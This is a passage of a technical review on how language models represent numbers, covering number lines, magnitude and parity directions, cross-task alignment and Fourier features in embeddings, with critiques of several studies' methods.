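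The two models also change order across layers, which the averages don't show. In layer 1, BERT's line correlates better with the log line than GPT-2's does, at 0.739 against 0.526. BERT's correlation then falls to −0.239 in layer 12, while GPT-2's stays between 0.526 and 0.685 in all layers. BERT's size effect, by contrast, rises from 0.617 in layer 1 to 0.911 in layer 11.

### What the scores can detect

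Neither the size score nor the log-line correlation is a good test of compression. The size effect is about pairs the same distance apart, but the size score averages over all pairs with the same smaller number. When the smaller number is 1, the larger one can be anything from 2 to 9, and the average distance is 4.5. When the smaller number is 8, the only pair is 8 and 9, with a distance of 1. As the smaller number rises, the average distance shrinks, so similarity rises even on an evenly spaced line.

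It helps to work out what some simple arrangements would score, assuming that similarity falls in proportion to distance along the line.

| Arrangement of the nine numbers | Size (R²) | Correlation with log line |
|---|---|---|
| In order, evenly spaced | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| In order, spaced logarithmically | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 1 at one end, 2 to 9 all at the other | 0.33 | 0.74 |

An evenly spaced number line has no size effect, yet it gets a perfect score on the size test, while a logarithmic line scores 0.88. BERT's high size score is therefore not evidence that its number line is compressed.

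The correlation with the log line mostly reflects order and the position of the number 1. An evenly spaced line scores 0.95, higher than any model in the tables. An arrangement in which only 1 stands apart scores 0.74, even though it doesn't distinguish between the other eight numbers. If 1 is at the left end and the other eight follow at even intervals in random order, the expected correlation is about 0.41. BERT's average of 0.368 is slightly below that, and GPT-2's 0.828 for digits is well above it. GPT-2's score is fairly good evidence of order but not of logarithmic spacing.

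GPT-2's line also has some numbers out of place. When Shah and colleagues averaged the model's cosines over all layers and formats, 2 lay far to the right of 1, and 9 lay far beyond 8. They suggest that 9 may be unusual because it is used in bargain prices. In BERT, 9 was 0.44 from its expected position on a line about one unit long, compared with 0.17 in GPT-2.

One-dimensional scaling puts the numbers on a line even when their vectors form a curve or vary in several directions. A low correlation could therefore mean that BERT's number vectors don't fit on one line, rather than that they lack information about size. That would also help explain how BERT can do well on the averaged cosines but badly on the recovered line.

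With only nine numbers, one oddly placed number, such as 2, affects eight of the 36 pairs. Averaging before fitting also hides the variation among individual pairs, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge for the size effect. An R² of 0.95 for distance comes from a fit to eight averages, and the average for a distance of eight is based on a single pair, 1 and 9. R² also doesn't show the direction of the slope, so a reversed effect could score just as highly.

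### A number with nothing before it

Shah and colleagues list the bare numbers as their inputs and mention no surrounding sentence. They used Hugging Face's software, and according to its *Transformers documentation*, the GPT-2 tokenizer adds no start symbol by default. If they kept that setting, each number was the first token GPT-2 read, whereas BERT would have read its start symbol first.

Timkey and van Schijndel found that GPT-2's first-token vectors are all nearly parallel. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced very large values in a few entries of these vectors to the token's position, not the word. In the smallest GPT-2, later tokens direct much of their attention to the first position. Setting the first token's own starting vector to zero left 99.7% of that attention in place, but replacing its position vector with that of the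 second position left only 3%. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 medium the first token's vector is typically close to ten times as long as those of other tokens.

GPT-2's number line therefore probably depends on small differences between nine nearly identical vectors. The cosines between them would all be close to 1, and rescaling these cosines to run from 0 to 1 would stretch the differences to fill the whole range. The order in those differences could still be real, since rescaling doesn't affect R².

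The layer-by-layer scores fit this inference. From layer 5 to layer 12, GPT-2's R² for the distance effect stays between 0.929 and 0.932, while BERT's ranges from 0.890 to 0.991. GPT-2's scores would barely change if the first token's vector kept nearly the same direction from layer to layer. Putting the same few words before every number would test this directly. Hu and colleagues later studied numbers in sentences.

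### Larger numbers and larger models

Nine numbers cover too small a range to distinguish logarithmic from even spacing with much confidence, so later studies used wider ranges. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) used numbers around successive powers of ten (1 to 20, 81 to 120, 981 to 1,020 and so on). They gave six next-token models prompts such as "7=7, 95=95, 1003=1003, 12=" and read the vector at the last equals sign.

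They then reduced the vectors to one dimension in two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, without using the values of the numbers. Partial least squares (PLS) is a supervised linear probe, which looks for the direction that varies most closely with those values. To measure spacing, they fitted the gaps between successive groups with

gapᵢ ≈ α · βⁱ

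so β is the factor by which the gap grows at each tenfold step. Even spacing gives β = 10 and logarithmic spacing gives β = 1. As a control for length, they repeated the experiment with random strings of letters, matched to the numbers by how many tokens they took up. "Order" in the table is the rank correlation between the PCA positions and the true order, or the assigned order in the case of the letter strings.

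| Model | β with PCA | β with PLS | Order, numbers | Order, letter strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.33 | 1.93 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 2.00 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

PCA gives a β near or below 1 in all six models, which means roughly logarithmic spacing or stronger compression. PLS gives a higher β in every model, and for Mistral it is above the value for even spacing, though with a very large margin of error. The result is weaker for Pythia and Mistral because their letter strings line up by length almost as well as their numbers line up by value. GPT-2 Large has the clearest result, because its numbers are in order and its letter strings are not.

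PCA and a linear probe can give different results for the same vectors. Suppose the vector for n has two entries, log₁₀ n and n/10,000. For numbers from 1 to 1,000, the first entry runs from 0 to 3 and the second from almost 0 to 0.1. Distances between the vectors depend almost entirely on the first entry, so PCA shows the numbers on a line with logarithmic spacing. A linear probe can recover n exactly from the second entry. The probe shows that an evenly spaced direction exists, although that direction has little effect on the overall arrangement.

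Some of the apparent conflict in this literature is about terminology. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained linear probes on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B as the models worked on addition problems. The probes predicted log₂ n rather than n in every experiment because the numbers had up to ten digits. "Linearly" here means that a linear map can recover the logarithm, so equal steps along the probe's direction multiply the number by a constant factor. The probes tracked the logarithm closely, but fewer than half of their predictions came within 1% of the actual number.

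In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) cites Zhu and colleagues as evidence that encoding is linear rather than logarithmic, but this misdescribes their probes. His own experiment tests spacing more directly. He put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five carrier sentences, averaged each number's vectors, and tested whether the distances between the averages matched differences in n, log n or a power of n. He studied the upper half of the layers in Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, and logarithmic spacing fit better than even spacing in all of them. In Llama's best layers, differences in log n explained 83% to 88% of the variation, while differences in n explained 14% to 32%. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct showed the same pattern, less strongly. Cacioli notes that other smooth forms of compression could fit about as well as a logarithm.

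The numbers also differ in length, but the number of digits explained only 8% to 15% of the variation in distances, compared with 55% to 63% for the logarithm. To check whether frequency alone could produce the pattern, Cacioli matched the 26 numbers with 26 nouns to which the model assigned about the same probabilities. Distances between the nouns were related to their meanings but hardly to their frequencies. This makes it less likely that the number line is just a frequency scale, as a simple version of Krajcsi and Kojouharova's account might suggest if applied to a model.

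Frequency may still explain why training produces compression. In OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text, Cacioli counted about 6 million mentions of whole numbers and found that the frequency of a number n falls roughly as n^(−0.77). Theories of efficient coding predict approximately logarithmic spacing for a distribution like this, because a system with limited capacity does best by representing common values more finely. If that explanation is right, masked models trained on similar text should have compressed number lines too. But AlQuabeh, Zhu, Cacioli and their colleagues tested only next-token models, so their results can't show whether compression requires next-token prediction. They also didn't vary how often each number appeared in training, so the link to frequency is only a correlation.

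Models' answers also show log compression, along with an effect of how the numbers are written. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with log distance and edit distance. Edit distance is the number of characters one has to change to turn one number into the other, so 100 is as close to 200 as it is to 101. Together, the two measures explained 73% of the variation in the ratings on average. Replacing log distance with plain numerical distance lowered that to 57%.

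Number representations may have structure beyond smooth compression. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports wave-like patterns in models' input embeddings for numbers, which a single line can't capture.

### From number lines to comparisons

A logarithmic number line in a model's vectors doesn't guarantee that the model can compare numbers. Cacioli asked the models which of two quantities was larger when the quantities were written in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 78.5% of the time, and its accuracy rose with the ratio between the numbers, from 75% at a ratio of 1.05 to 89% at a ratio of 3, much as human accuracy does. Mistral was right 74.8% of the time, but its accuracy depended more on the difference between the numbers than on their ratio. The version of Llama without instruction training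 had a logarithmic line that was at least as clear, but it answered at chance, probably because it couldn't follow the instructions.

Cacioli also moved Llama's vectors along the direction that best predicted the logarithm. In layer 5, where the log line was still weak, this changed the probabilities of the answers about four times as much as moving the vectors in a random direction. In layer 23, where the line was clearest, it changed them only 1.2 times as much. Even in layer 5, the change was only about 3 percentage points. In later layers, the model may use information about size in a way that moving along a single direction doesn't reveal.

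Other interventions had larger effects. When Zhu and colleagues shifted Mistral's vectors along their probe's direction in six middle layers during addition problems, the model gave a larger answer 73% of the time. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues changed models' answers to questions such as who was born first by altering a few dimensions that carry numerical information.

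In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) compared the numerical information in models' vectors with the models' answers. They tested seven next-token models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Linear probes recovered the logarithm of each number, with a typical error of 2.3% for Mistral 7B on these prompts and 19% on scientific papers. The low error depended on training the probe on both notations. A probe trained on one notation explained at most 56% of the variation in the other, so the two notations don't automatically share a number line.

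A linear classifier identified the larger number from the vector at the end of the question with 94% to 99% accuracy, depending on the model. When the models answered in words after seeing one example, they were right only 50% to 70% of the time. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, and the correct answer in the example was also the second number. Swapping the numbers in the example made Llama 2 choose the first number instead.

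Training the models on the comparison task raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%. Adding the classifier's error to the training loss, which also trained the vectors to separate larger from smaller numbers, raised accuracy to 95%. Most of the improvement came from learning to answer the question, and a smaller part from changing the number vectors.

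## Numbers inside sentences: quantity, comparison, arithmetic and parity

GPT-2's number line was probably distorted because each number was the first token, and putting words before the number avoids this problem. Hu and colleagues placed the numbers one to nine in sentences about counting, comparing, calculating and classifying, and tested whether the numbers' representations keep the same arrangement across tasks. They hypothesized that the relations between numbers are shared across tasks, though the vectors themselves may change. They tested BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math. The two Qwen models learn by next-token prediction, and Qwen2.5-Math is Qwen2.5 with further training on mathematical text.

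### The sentences

Hu and colleagues wrote five sentences for each task and recorded the vector of one number in each sentence. The examples below show that number in bold.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | I have a total of **3** apples. |
| Comparison, greater | A number bigger than two is **three**. |
| Comparison, smaller | A number lower than two is **one**. |
| Arithmetic, number as operand | The product of 1 and **3** is 3. |
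| Arithmetic, number as result | Zero added to three gives **three**. |
| Parity | The set of odd numbers includes **three** |
| Primality | Example of prime value is **5**. |
| Successor | The number after two is **three**. |
| Predecessor | The number before four is **three**. |

Each task used both digits and number words. Hu and colleagues took the vectors from three quarters of the way up the layers, scaled them to length 1 and, for most analyses, averaged the vectors of each digit. They report that the middle and late layers preserve the arrangement.

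In most of these sentences the number comes last, so GPT-2's vector for it can use information from every word that BERT's can, and the direction of attention makes little difference. Direction matters more in the quantity and operand sentences, where only BERT's vector for "3" can use information from "apples" or the result of the multiplication, which come later.

The sentences also contain clues to the number. "Two" precedes "three" in both the "greater" and the successor examples, and the parity example includes the word "odd", so a vector for "three" can reflect the surrounding words as well as the number itself. Hu and colleagues also inserted numbers at random into 900 seven-word pieces of Wikipedia, where the surrounding words give no information about the number, and collected 450 pieces in which a number occurred naturally. In Qwen2.5-Math, the numbers kept a stable order across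 these texts and the task sentences, although the two-dimensional plot shows only a limited part of the variation.

### The same order in each task

In both BERT and Qwen2.5-Math, the vectors for the numbers one to nine were in numerical order within each task. BERT's vectors for the comparison, ordinal and arithmetic tasks overlapped considerably. Qwen2.5-Math separated the tasks more finely, for example placing addition and multiplication results in different clusters.

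Hu and colleagues also tested the distance, size and ratio effects, again using cosines in place of reaction times. The distance and ratio effects fit almost perfectly in both models. The size effect was steady across tasks in BERT but varied in Qwen2.5-Math, which showed it for "greater" comparisons and successors but not for "smaller" comparisons and predecessors. They take this to mean that the logic of the task affects Qwen2.5-Math more than general magnitude does. The wording is another possible explanation, since "greater" and successor sentences both mention a smaller number first, while the other two mention a larger one first.

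As in Shah and colleagues' study, the size measure doesn't hold distance constant. If similarity falls in proportion to distance, numbers spaced evenly on a line would still give a correlation of 0.5 across the 36 pairs, which is statistically significant. BERT's steady size effect may therefore reflect little more than its steady distance effect.

### What a disparity of 0.01 means

The main evidence for a shared arrangement comes from Procrustes alignment, which rotates, shifts and rescales one set of points to fit another. The average disparity between tasks, pooled over all four models, was about 0.010. When Hu and colleagues shuffled which vector belonged to which number, the disparity rose to between 0.077 and 0.273. They left parity and primality out of this analysis because those tasks had distinct structures.

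The version in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, centres both sets of points and scales each to a total squared size of 1 before fitting, so a disparity of 0 means a perfect match and 0.010 means that 1% of the squared size remains unmatched. On this scale, some simple arrangements of nine numbers would give the following disparities.

| First arrangement | Second arrangement | Disparity |
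|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced line | The same line, running the other way | 0 |
| Evenly spaced line | The same line with 8 and 9 swapped | 0.03 |
| Evenly spaced line | Logarithmic line | 0.09 |
| Evenly spaced line | Line in random order | 0.88 on average |
| Nine random vectors in 768 dimensions | Nine other random vectors | About 0.006 |

The last row shows that two sets of vectors with nothing in common can have a disparity below 0.010. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are all nearly the same distance apart, so a rotation can lay any nine of them almost exactly on any other nine. A disparity of 0.010 would be strong evidence if the numbers lay on a line, because swapping 8 and 9 there gives a disparity three times as large.

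Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe this as a general problem. Many measures of similarity between networks, including Procrustes, give unrelated data a good score when dimensions outnumber data points. They recommend shuffling the correspondence at least 200 times and comparing the real score with the shuffled ones. Hu and colleagues' shuffled disparities are about 8 to 27 times the real one, so chance matching can't explain why each number keeps much the same position relative to the others.

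The shuffled disparities are far below the 0.88 expected of a line, which suggests that much of each number's vector is peculiar to that number. For instance, if 20% to 40% of the variation lay along an evenly spaced number line and the rest were spread evenly over the other possible directions, shuffling would give disparities of about 0.09 to 0.27. This inference assumes SciPy's scale, but the formula that Hu and colleagues print doesn't mention scaling to unit size. Without that scaling, disparities also shrink when all the vectors are close together, though the ratio of real to shuffled disparities remains meaningful.

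Alignment also doesn't show that the shared arrangement is a number line. Nine nouns, such as "river", "lamp" and "goat", would align well across tasks if each noun's vector stayed roughly the same from sentence to sentence, and shuffling would spoil the match, just as with numbers. The evidence for order comes from the plots and the distance effect. Averaging over sentences also makes alignment easier, because it removes some of the variation between them.

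The simplest explanation for the alignment is that the same token starts from the same vector in every sentence, and each layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) provide some support in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*. They trained probes to recover numbers from six next-token models, using text about time, arithmetic, medicine and cooking. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one layer usually worked on the others too, except the first and last. They attribute this mainly to each layer adding to the vector it receives. Cacioli found that the distances between vectors in his own carrier sentences correlated with the number (0.93) but not with the sentence around it (about zero).

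The choice of sentences can affect what a probe learns. In the Llama model, Štefánik and colleagues found that probes trained on natural text also worked on artificial mathematical prompts, but probes trained on the artificial prompts did not work on natural text. Many of Hu and colleagues' task sentences resemble the artificial prompts, so their Wikipedia samples are a useful check on whether their results hold for natural text.

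### Digits and number words

In BERT, "3" and "three" lie in separate regions, although the digits and the number words seem to be arranged in parallel. The arrangements are also nearly parallel in Qwen2.5-Math. Hu and colleagues conclude that numbers have the same relations to one another in both formats but different positions, which they see as contrary to the hypothesis that networks converge on a single ideal representation.

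Masked training doesn't seem to be necessary for a model to represent "3" and "three" separately, since Qwen2.5-Math, a next-token model, also keeps them apart. BERT has to restore the exact token that was masked, but next-token models also have to choose between the two formats when a number comes next. The published plots don't include GPT-2, so it remains open whether the formats are further apart in BERT than in GPT-2.

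Parallel layouts could help explain why Yuchi and colleagues' probes transferred poorly between ordinary and scientific notation, even though a probe trained on both worked very well. Suppose one notation's number line is a shifted copy of the other's. A probe trained on the first could put the numbers on the second in the right order, but its predictions would all be off by the same amount. Training on both lets the probe find a direction unaffected by the offset. Correlating the predicted and true values would distinguish a constant offset from a real difference in arrangement.

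The way a quantity is written can affect a model's representation of it more than its size does. Cacioli found that equal durations or distances in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", were represented less alike than different quantities in the same unit. Llama and Mistral represented both durations and distances on a roughly logarithmic scale, but answered at chance when asked which of two was larger. Cacioli acknowledges that the mixed units may explain the chance-level answers, because the questions also required conversion.

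### Magnitude, parity and primality

The results on number properties are for Qwen2.5-Math only. Hu and colleagues used linear regression to find a magnitude direction, and took the difference between the average vectors for even and odd numbers as a parity direction. The angle between the two was 88.8°, almost a right angle. The angle between the magnitude direction and the direction separating primes from composites was 68.8°. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model represents parity independently of magnitude, while primality is partly coupled to magnitude.

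A right angle is weak evidence of independence in Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584-dimensional space, because two random directions there are typically within about a degree of perpendicular. The choice of numbers also makes a right angle more likely, because the odd numbers from 1 to 9 and the even ones both average 5. Subtracting one group's average representation from the other's therefore cancels an evenly spaced magnitude component, however the model represents parity.

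The 68.8° angle is much too far from 90° to be chance. Hu and colleagues point out that it also follows from the numbers themselves, since composites become more common as numbers grow. The primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 average 4.25 and the composites 4, 6, 8 and 9 average 6.75, so the direction from primes to composites has to run partly along magnitude. A model with an ordinary number line and no concept of primality would also show an angle below 90°.

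Both directions are also hard to estimate, because nine numbers, two formats and five sentences give at most 90 vectors in 3,584 dimensions. Cacioli had the same problem with 26 values in 4,096 dimensions, and his probe fit perfectly in every layer. He therefore checked that the main axis of variation also correlated with the logarithm of the numbers.

A more basic problem is that the parity and primality examples name the category. If "The set of odd numbers includes three" is paired with a version that uses "even" and "four", the model can separate the groups by carrying "odd" or "even" forward to the number. The same applies to "prime". Hu and colleagues' plot shows odd and even numbers in distinct groups in both formats, but that separation could come more from the sentence than from what the model has learned about the number. Testing the parity direction on their randomly inserted numbers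 would remove this clue.

### Do the tasks occupy separate subspaces?

Hu and colleagues also compared the sets of directions, or subspaces, that the digits' vectors use in different tasks, again in Qwen2.5-Math. They took the main directions v₁, …, v_k of task A and measured how much of task B's variation lay along them:

Overlap = Σᵢ Var(X_B vᵢ) / Var(X_B)

where X_B holds the centred vectors of task B. For most pairs of tasks, the overlap was below 0.2. Successor and predecessor were among the exceptions, at 0.36 and 0.42 depending on which came first. Canonical correlations, which allow any linear map between the tasks, were typically 0.80 to 0.90, though lower for parity and primality. Hu and colleagues infer that the model keeps tasks in separate subspaces to avoid interference and moves between them by linear transformations.

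An overlap of 0.2 is low compared with 1 but high compared with chance. Nine digits in five sentences give 45 vectors, which span at most 44 directions after centring, and 44 random directions out of 3,584 would capture only 1.2% of the variation. The calculation also used individual vectors rather than an average for each number, so two tasks could represent the numbers in the same directions and still have a low overlap because their sentences are worded differently. Averaging each number's vectors first would show how much of the separation comes from the numbers rather than the wording.

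The high canonical correlations are partly to be expected. If nine vectors are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any other nine vectors in any order, so it could match the 3 of one task to the 8 of another just as easily as to the 3. As long as the model keeps the nine digits distinct, part of the correlation will be high whether or not they form a number line. Some correlation would also arise by chance. If Hu and colleagues had kept 20 components per task, for example, two unrelated sets of 45 vectors would have an average squared correlation of about 0.45. They report a shuffled baseline for Procrustes but not for these correlations. The Procrustes result is better evidence that the tasks share relations between numbers, because rotation and uniform scaling can't rearrange the numbers.

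None of these analyses changes the vectors and observes the model's output, so the claim that separate subspaces prevent interference remains a hypothesis.

### BERT, GPT-2 and the missing comparison

Hu and colleagues included BERT and GPT-2 to isolate the effect of the training objective, but the only numerical result they publish that includes GPT-2 is the pooled Procrustes average. They give detailed results for BERT and Qwen2.5-Math, which they describe as representative of the trends across BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. If GPT-2 follows the same trends, that suggests the models arrange numbers in a similar way and the objective does not have a strong effect.

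The pooled disparity establishes less on its own. Hu and colleagues describe it as a disparity between tasks. If they compared tasks within each model and then averaged the results, the average would be low even if BERT kept one arrangement across its tasks and GPT-2 kept a different one. Comparing BERT's nine averaged vectors directly with GPT-2's, and then with shuffled ones, would test whether the two models agree.

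The contrasts between BERT and Qwen2.5-Math can't be attributed to the training objective either, because Qwen2.5-Math also has about 70 times as many parameters, a different architecture, and far more mathematical training text. Qwen2.5 would be a better comparison for Qwen2.5-Math, since the two share an objective and an architecture. If Qwen2.5 has a steady size effect like BERT's, mathematical training would explain the variation in Qwen2.5-Math better than next-token prediction would.

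Hu and colleagues have released their code and data, and their sentences would suit a more direct test of the objective's effect. In the successor example, GPT-2 only has to predict a full stop after "three", which hardly requires its upper layers to keep the number prominent, whereas BERT is trained to recover "three" itself. In "I have a total of 3 apples", the number affects the next word mainly by making it plural, which might set 1 apart from the other eight numbers. If the objective shapes how number vectors are arranged, the arrangement should vary more between these sentences in GPT-2 than in BERT, and this difference should grow towards the last layer.

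## Repeating patterns in number embeddings: parity and last digit

Hu and colleagues tested parity on only nine numbers, in sentences that often named the answer. The embedding table, which holds each token's starting vector, makes it possible to test more numbers without using sentences. Llama 3's tokenizer has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so each has its own embedding. The tokens "12" and "22" are separate vocabulary entries that carry no information about their digits. If the embeddings group numbers by last digit, the model must have learned this from how people use numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied which features of the text, architecture and training produce this grouping.

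### Treating the embeddings as a signal

With the embeddings lined up in numerical order, each vector entry becomes a sequence of 1,000 values. A Fourier transform splits such a sequence into waves, much as it splits a sound into pitches:

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σₙ e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

Here e(n) is the embedding of n, N is how many numbers there are, and ν is the frequency, so the exponential repeats every 1/ν numbers. The power at frequency ν is the squared length of F(ν). At period 2, the exponential alternates between +1 and −1, so the transform adds the embeddings of even numbers and subtracts those of odd ones.

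Suppose the numbers 0 to 7 have one-entry embeddings 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1. The alternating sum is 8, which gives a power of 8 at period 2. The only other power comes from the constant average, so the sequence has a spike at period 2, meaning a peak relative to the neighbouring frequencies. If the embeddings are instead 0, 1, 2, …, 7, the alternating sum is −4 and the power at period 2 is 2. The neighbouring frequency has slightly more power, 2.3, so there is no spike at period 2.

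An earlier paper by much the same team, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024), found spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, for the numbers 0 to 520. The team also trained the model further on addition, until it was right 99.7% of the time, and then removed some of the waves from the outputs of its layers. Accuracy fell to 27% without the short-period waves and to 6% without the long-period ones. The model's errors were multiples of 10 when the team removed long periods from the feed-forward parts only, and smaller than 6 when they removed short periods from the attention parts only. The long waves therefore seem to supply the rough size of the answer and the short ones its last digit.

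The smallest GPT-2, trained on addition from random weights, reached only 54% accuracy. When the researchers gave it frozen pretrained embeddings and trained the rest from random weights, it reached 100% in all five runs. Pretraining on text had evidently made the embeddings more useful for addition. Since the experiment replaced all the embeddings at once, it can't show that the spikes caused the improvement.

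### Why a spike doesn't guarantee separate classes

To test whether the embeddings separate numbers by last digit, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the remainder when n is divided by T. For T = 2 this is parity, and for T = 10 it is the last digit. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

The score, multiplied by 100, is 0 at chance and 100 for a perfect probe. A last-digit score of 85.4 means the probe was right about 87% of the time. The probes classified numbers they had not seen in training, so memorising labels could not raise the score.

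Fu and colleagues found the spikes in every released model they examined, including Mamba, the older static embeddings GloVe and FastText, and Transformers such as GPT-2 and Llama 3. Even the counts of each number in the training text have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, probably because people write round numbers more often than others.

Fu and colleagues trained a Transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on the same text. The LSTM's embeddings had more total power than the Transformer's at periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2 (10 divided by 1 through 5), but probes on the LSTM's embeddings predicted parity and last digit no better than chance.

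They also proved that this can happen. For any period T, any amount of power C and any margin ε, there are embeddings with power above C at the frequencies belonging to T that no linear classifier can sort into the T classes with an accuracy more than ε above chance. The proof uses embeddings with a single entry:

e(n) = A·(n mod T) + B·⌊n/T⌋

With T = 10, the embedding of 47 is 7A + 4B, so A sets the spacing between last digits and B sets the spacing between tens. The paper's example uses the numbers 0 to 999 and A = 5.

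- If B = 0.03, numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 start at 40. The ten last digits form ten separate bands, and a linear classifier can tell them apart perfectly.
- If B = 31, numbers ending in 7 run from 35 to 3,104 and those ending in 8 from 40 to 3,109. A linear classifier can only cut the line into ten stretches, one for each digit, so it is right about 11% of the time.

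In both cases, the average embeddings for consecutive last digits are still 5 apart, so the power at period 10 is the same.

However, the theorem is about power, and high power does not always produce a visible spike. In this construction, the power at period 10 is about (10A/B)² times the power at the neighbouring frequencies. With B = 31 the ratio is 2.6, a clear peak. The proof requires B to be greater than 9A, which is 45 here, and the ratio is then at most 1.2. At B = 50 the embedding is 5n, a straight ramp with no spike. The illustration with B = 31 therefore supports the claim about spikes better than the theorem does, and the LSTM shows the same thing in a trained model.

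(The theorem also states that no linear probe can beat chance if the power is zero, which is slightly too strong. If 0, 1, 2 and 3 have the embeddings −1, 0, 1 and 0, the power at period 2 is zero, but calling everything above 0.5 even gets three of the four right. The statement does hold for logistic regression, the type of probe in the paper, when it is fully trained on all the numbers.)

How well a probe can separate classes depends on how far apart they are compared with the variation within each class. Along the best direction for separating last digits, this ratio was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the Transformer.

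Štefánik and colleagues compared the number embeddings of eight next-token models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families, and found that the 63 strongest frequencies were identical. Some of that agreement could come from how often each number appears in text, which makes it weaker evidence that models share a way of representing numbers. The probes in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* are better evidence, because they recovered the exact number from its embedding with very high accuracy in nearly every model.

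### Which features of the text matter

For their controlled runs, Fu and colleagues trained Transformers with about 300 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. All the models learned by next-token prediction, and the runs differed only in the training text or in how much of it the model could use at once.

| Training condition | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text, 1,024 tokens at a time | 85.4 |
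| Numbers swapped with a run of numbers from other texts | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random, by overall frequency | Chance |
| At most one number per segment | 45.0 |
| At most two numbers per segment | 53.0 |
| At most eight numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |

The spikes remained in every condition, even when each number was drawn at random. Number frequencies are therefore enough to produce spikes, but not to separate numbers by last digit.

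Swapping keeps realistic sequences of numbers but breaks their connection with the surrounding words. The score fell by 57 points, so much of what the model learns about last digits comes from those words. For example, prices often end in 9. Even with windows of two tokens, where a number's only context is one neighbouring token, the model got almost half of its full score.

The contribution of other numbers is harder to isolate. Fu and colleagues left the text unchanged but divided it into segments with one number each, placing each boundary halfway between two numbers, and blocked attention between segments. This also shortens the context, so part of the drop to 45.0 could come from losing words rather than numbers. Short windows have the same problem because they remove other numbers along with distant words.

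The model uses the same embedding table to represent a number in the context and to score it as a possible prediction. Training therefore adjusts the embedding of "12" using both the text that follows it and the text that precedes it, even though attention runs only one way. This matters for comparing objectives because attention direction should limit these embeddings less than it limits the vectors in higher layers.

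Two methods that use words on both sides did worse on the same text. Word2vec, which learns one static vector per word by predicting nearby words, scored 29.3. PPMI, a table of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance, scored 27.1. Using the words to the right is therefore not enough to produce a high score, though these methods are also much simpler than a Transformer.

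The full Transformer scored 96.1 for parity, 63.5 for the remainder after division by 5 and 34.9 for division by 4, but stayed near chance for division by 3, 7 or 9. The score for division by 5 was 22 points lower than the score for the last digit, even though the last digit determines that remainder. A linear probe for division by 5 has to put 3 and 8 in the same class, which is difficult if their vectors lie far apart.

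The smallest released GPT-2 scored 99.4 for parity and 99.9 for last digit on the 819 numbers that have their own tokens. Its embeddings therefore separate odd from even numbers without sentence context. GPT-2 was at chance for division by 3, while Llama 3 8B scored 99.8. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, also scored 84.4 for division by 7. These models differ in size and training data, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

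### Architecture and optimizer

Fu and colleagues then kept the text fixed and varied the architecture and the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. The table gives last-digit scores for two newer recurrent models, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, with the optimizers Muon and AdamW.

| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
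| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | About 0 |

All four architectures learned to predict the next token of the same text, and all four had the spikes, but a linear probe could not read last digit or parity from the LSTM's embeddings. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference, so its depth doesn't explain the failure. Changing its architecture by adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output as in a Transformer, produced much of the missing structure and raised the scores to 39 for last digit and 85 for parity.

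The optimizer made a difference of 13 points for the Transformer, and the better choice depended on the architecture.

Fu and colleagues trained no sequence model with masked prediction, even in their appendix, and BERT is not among the eight released models whose embeddings they probed. They therefore did not run the most direct test of the objective's effect, which would be to train the same Transformer on the same text with masked prediction. The spikes would almost certainly still appear, since number frequencies alone can produce them, but the last-digit score is hard to predict.

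### Tokenizers and addition

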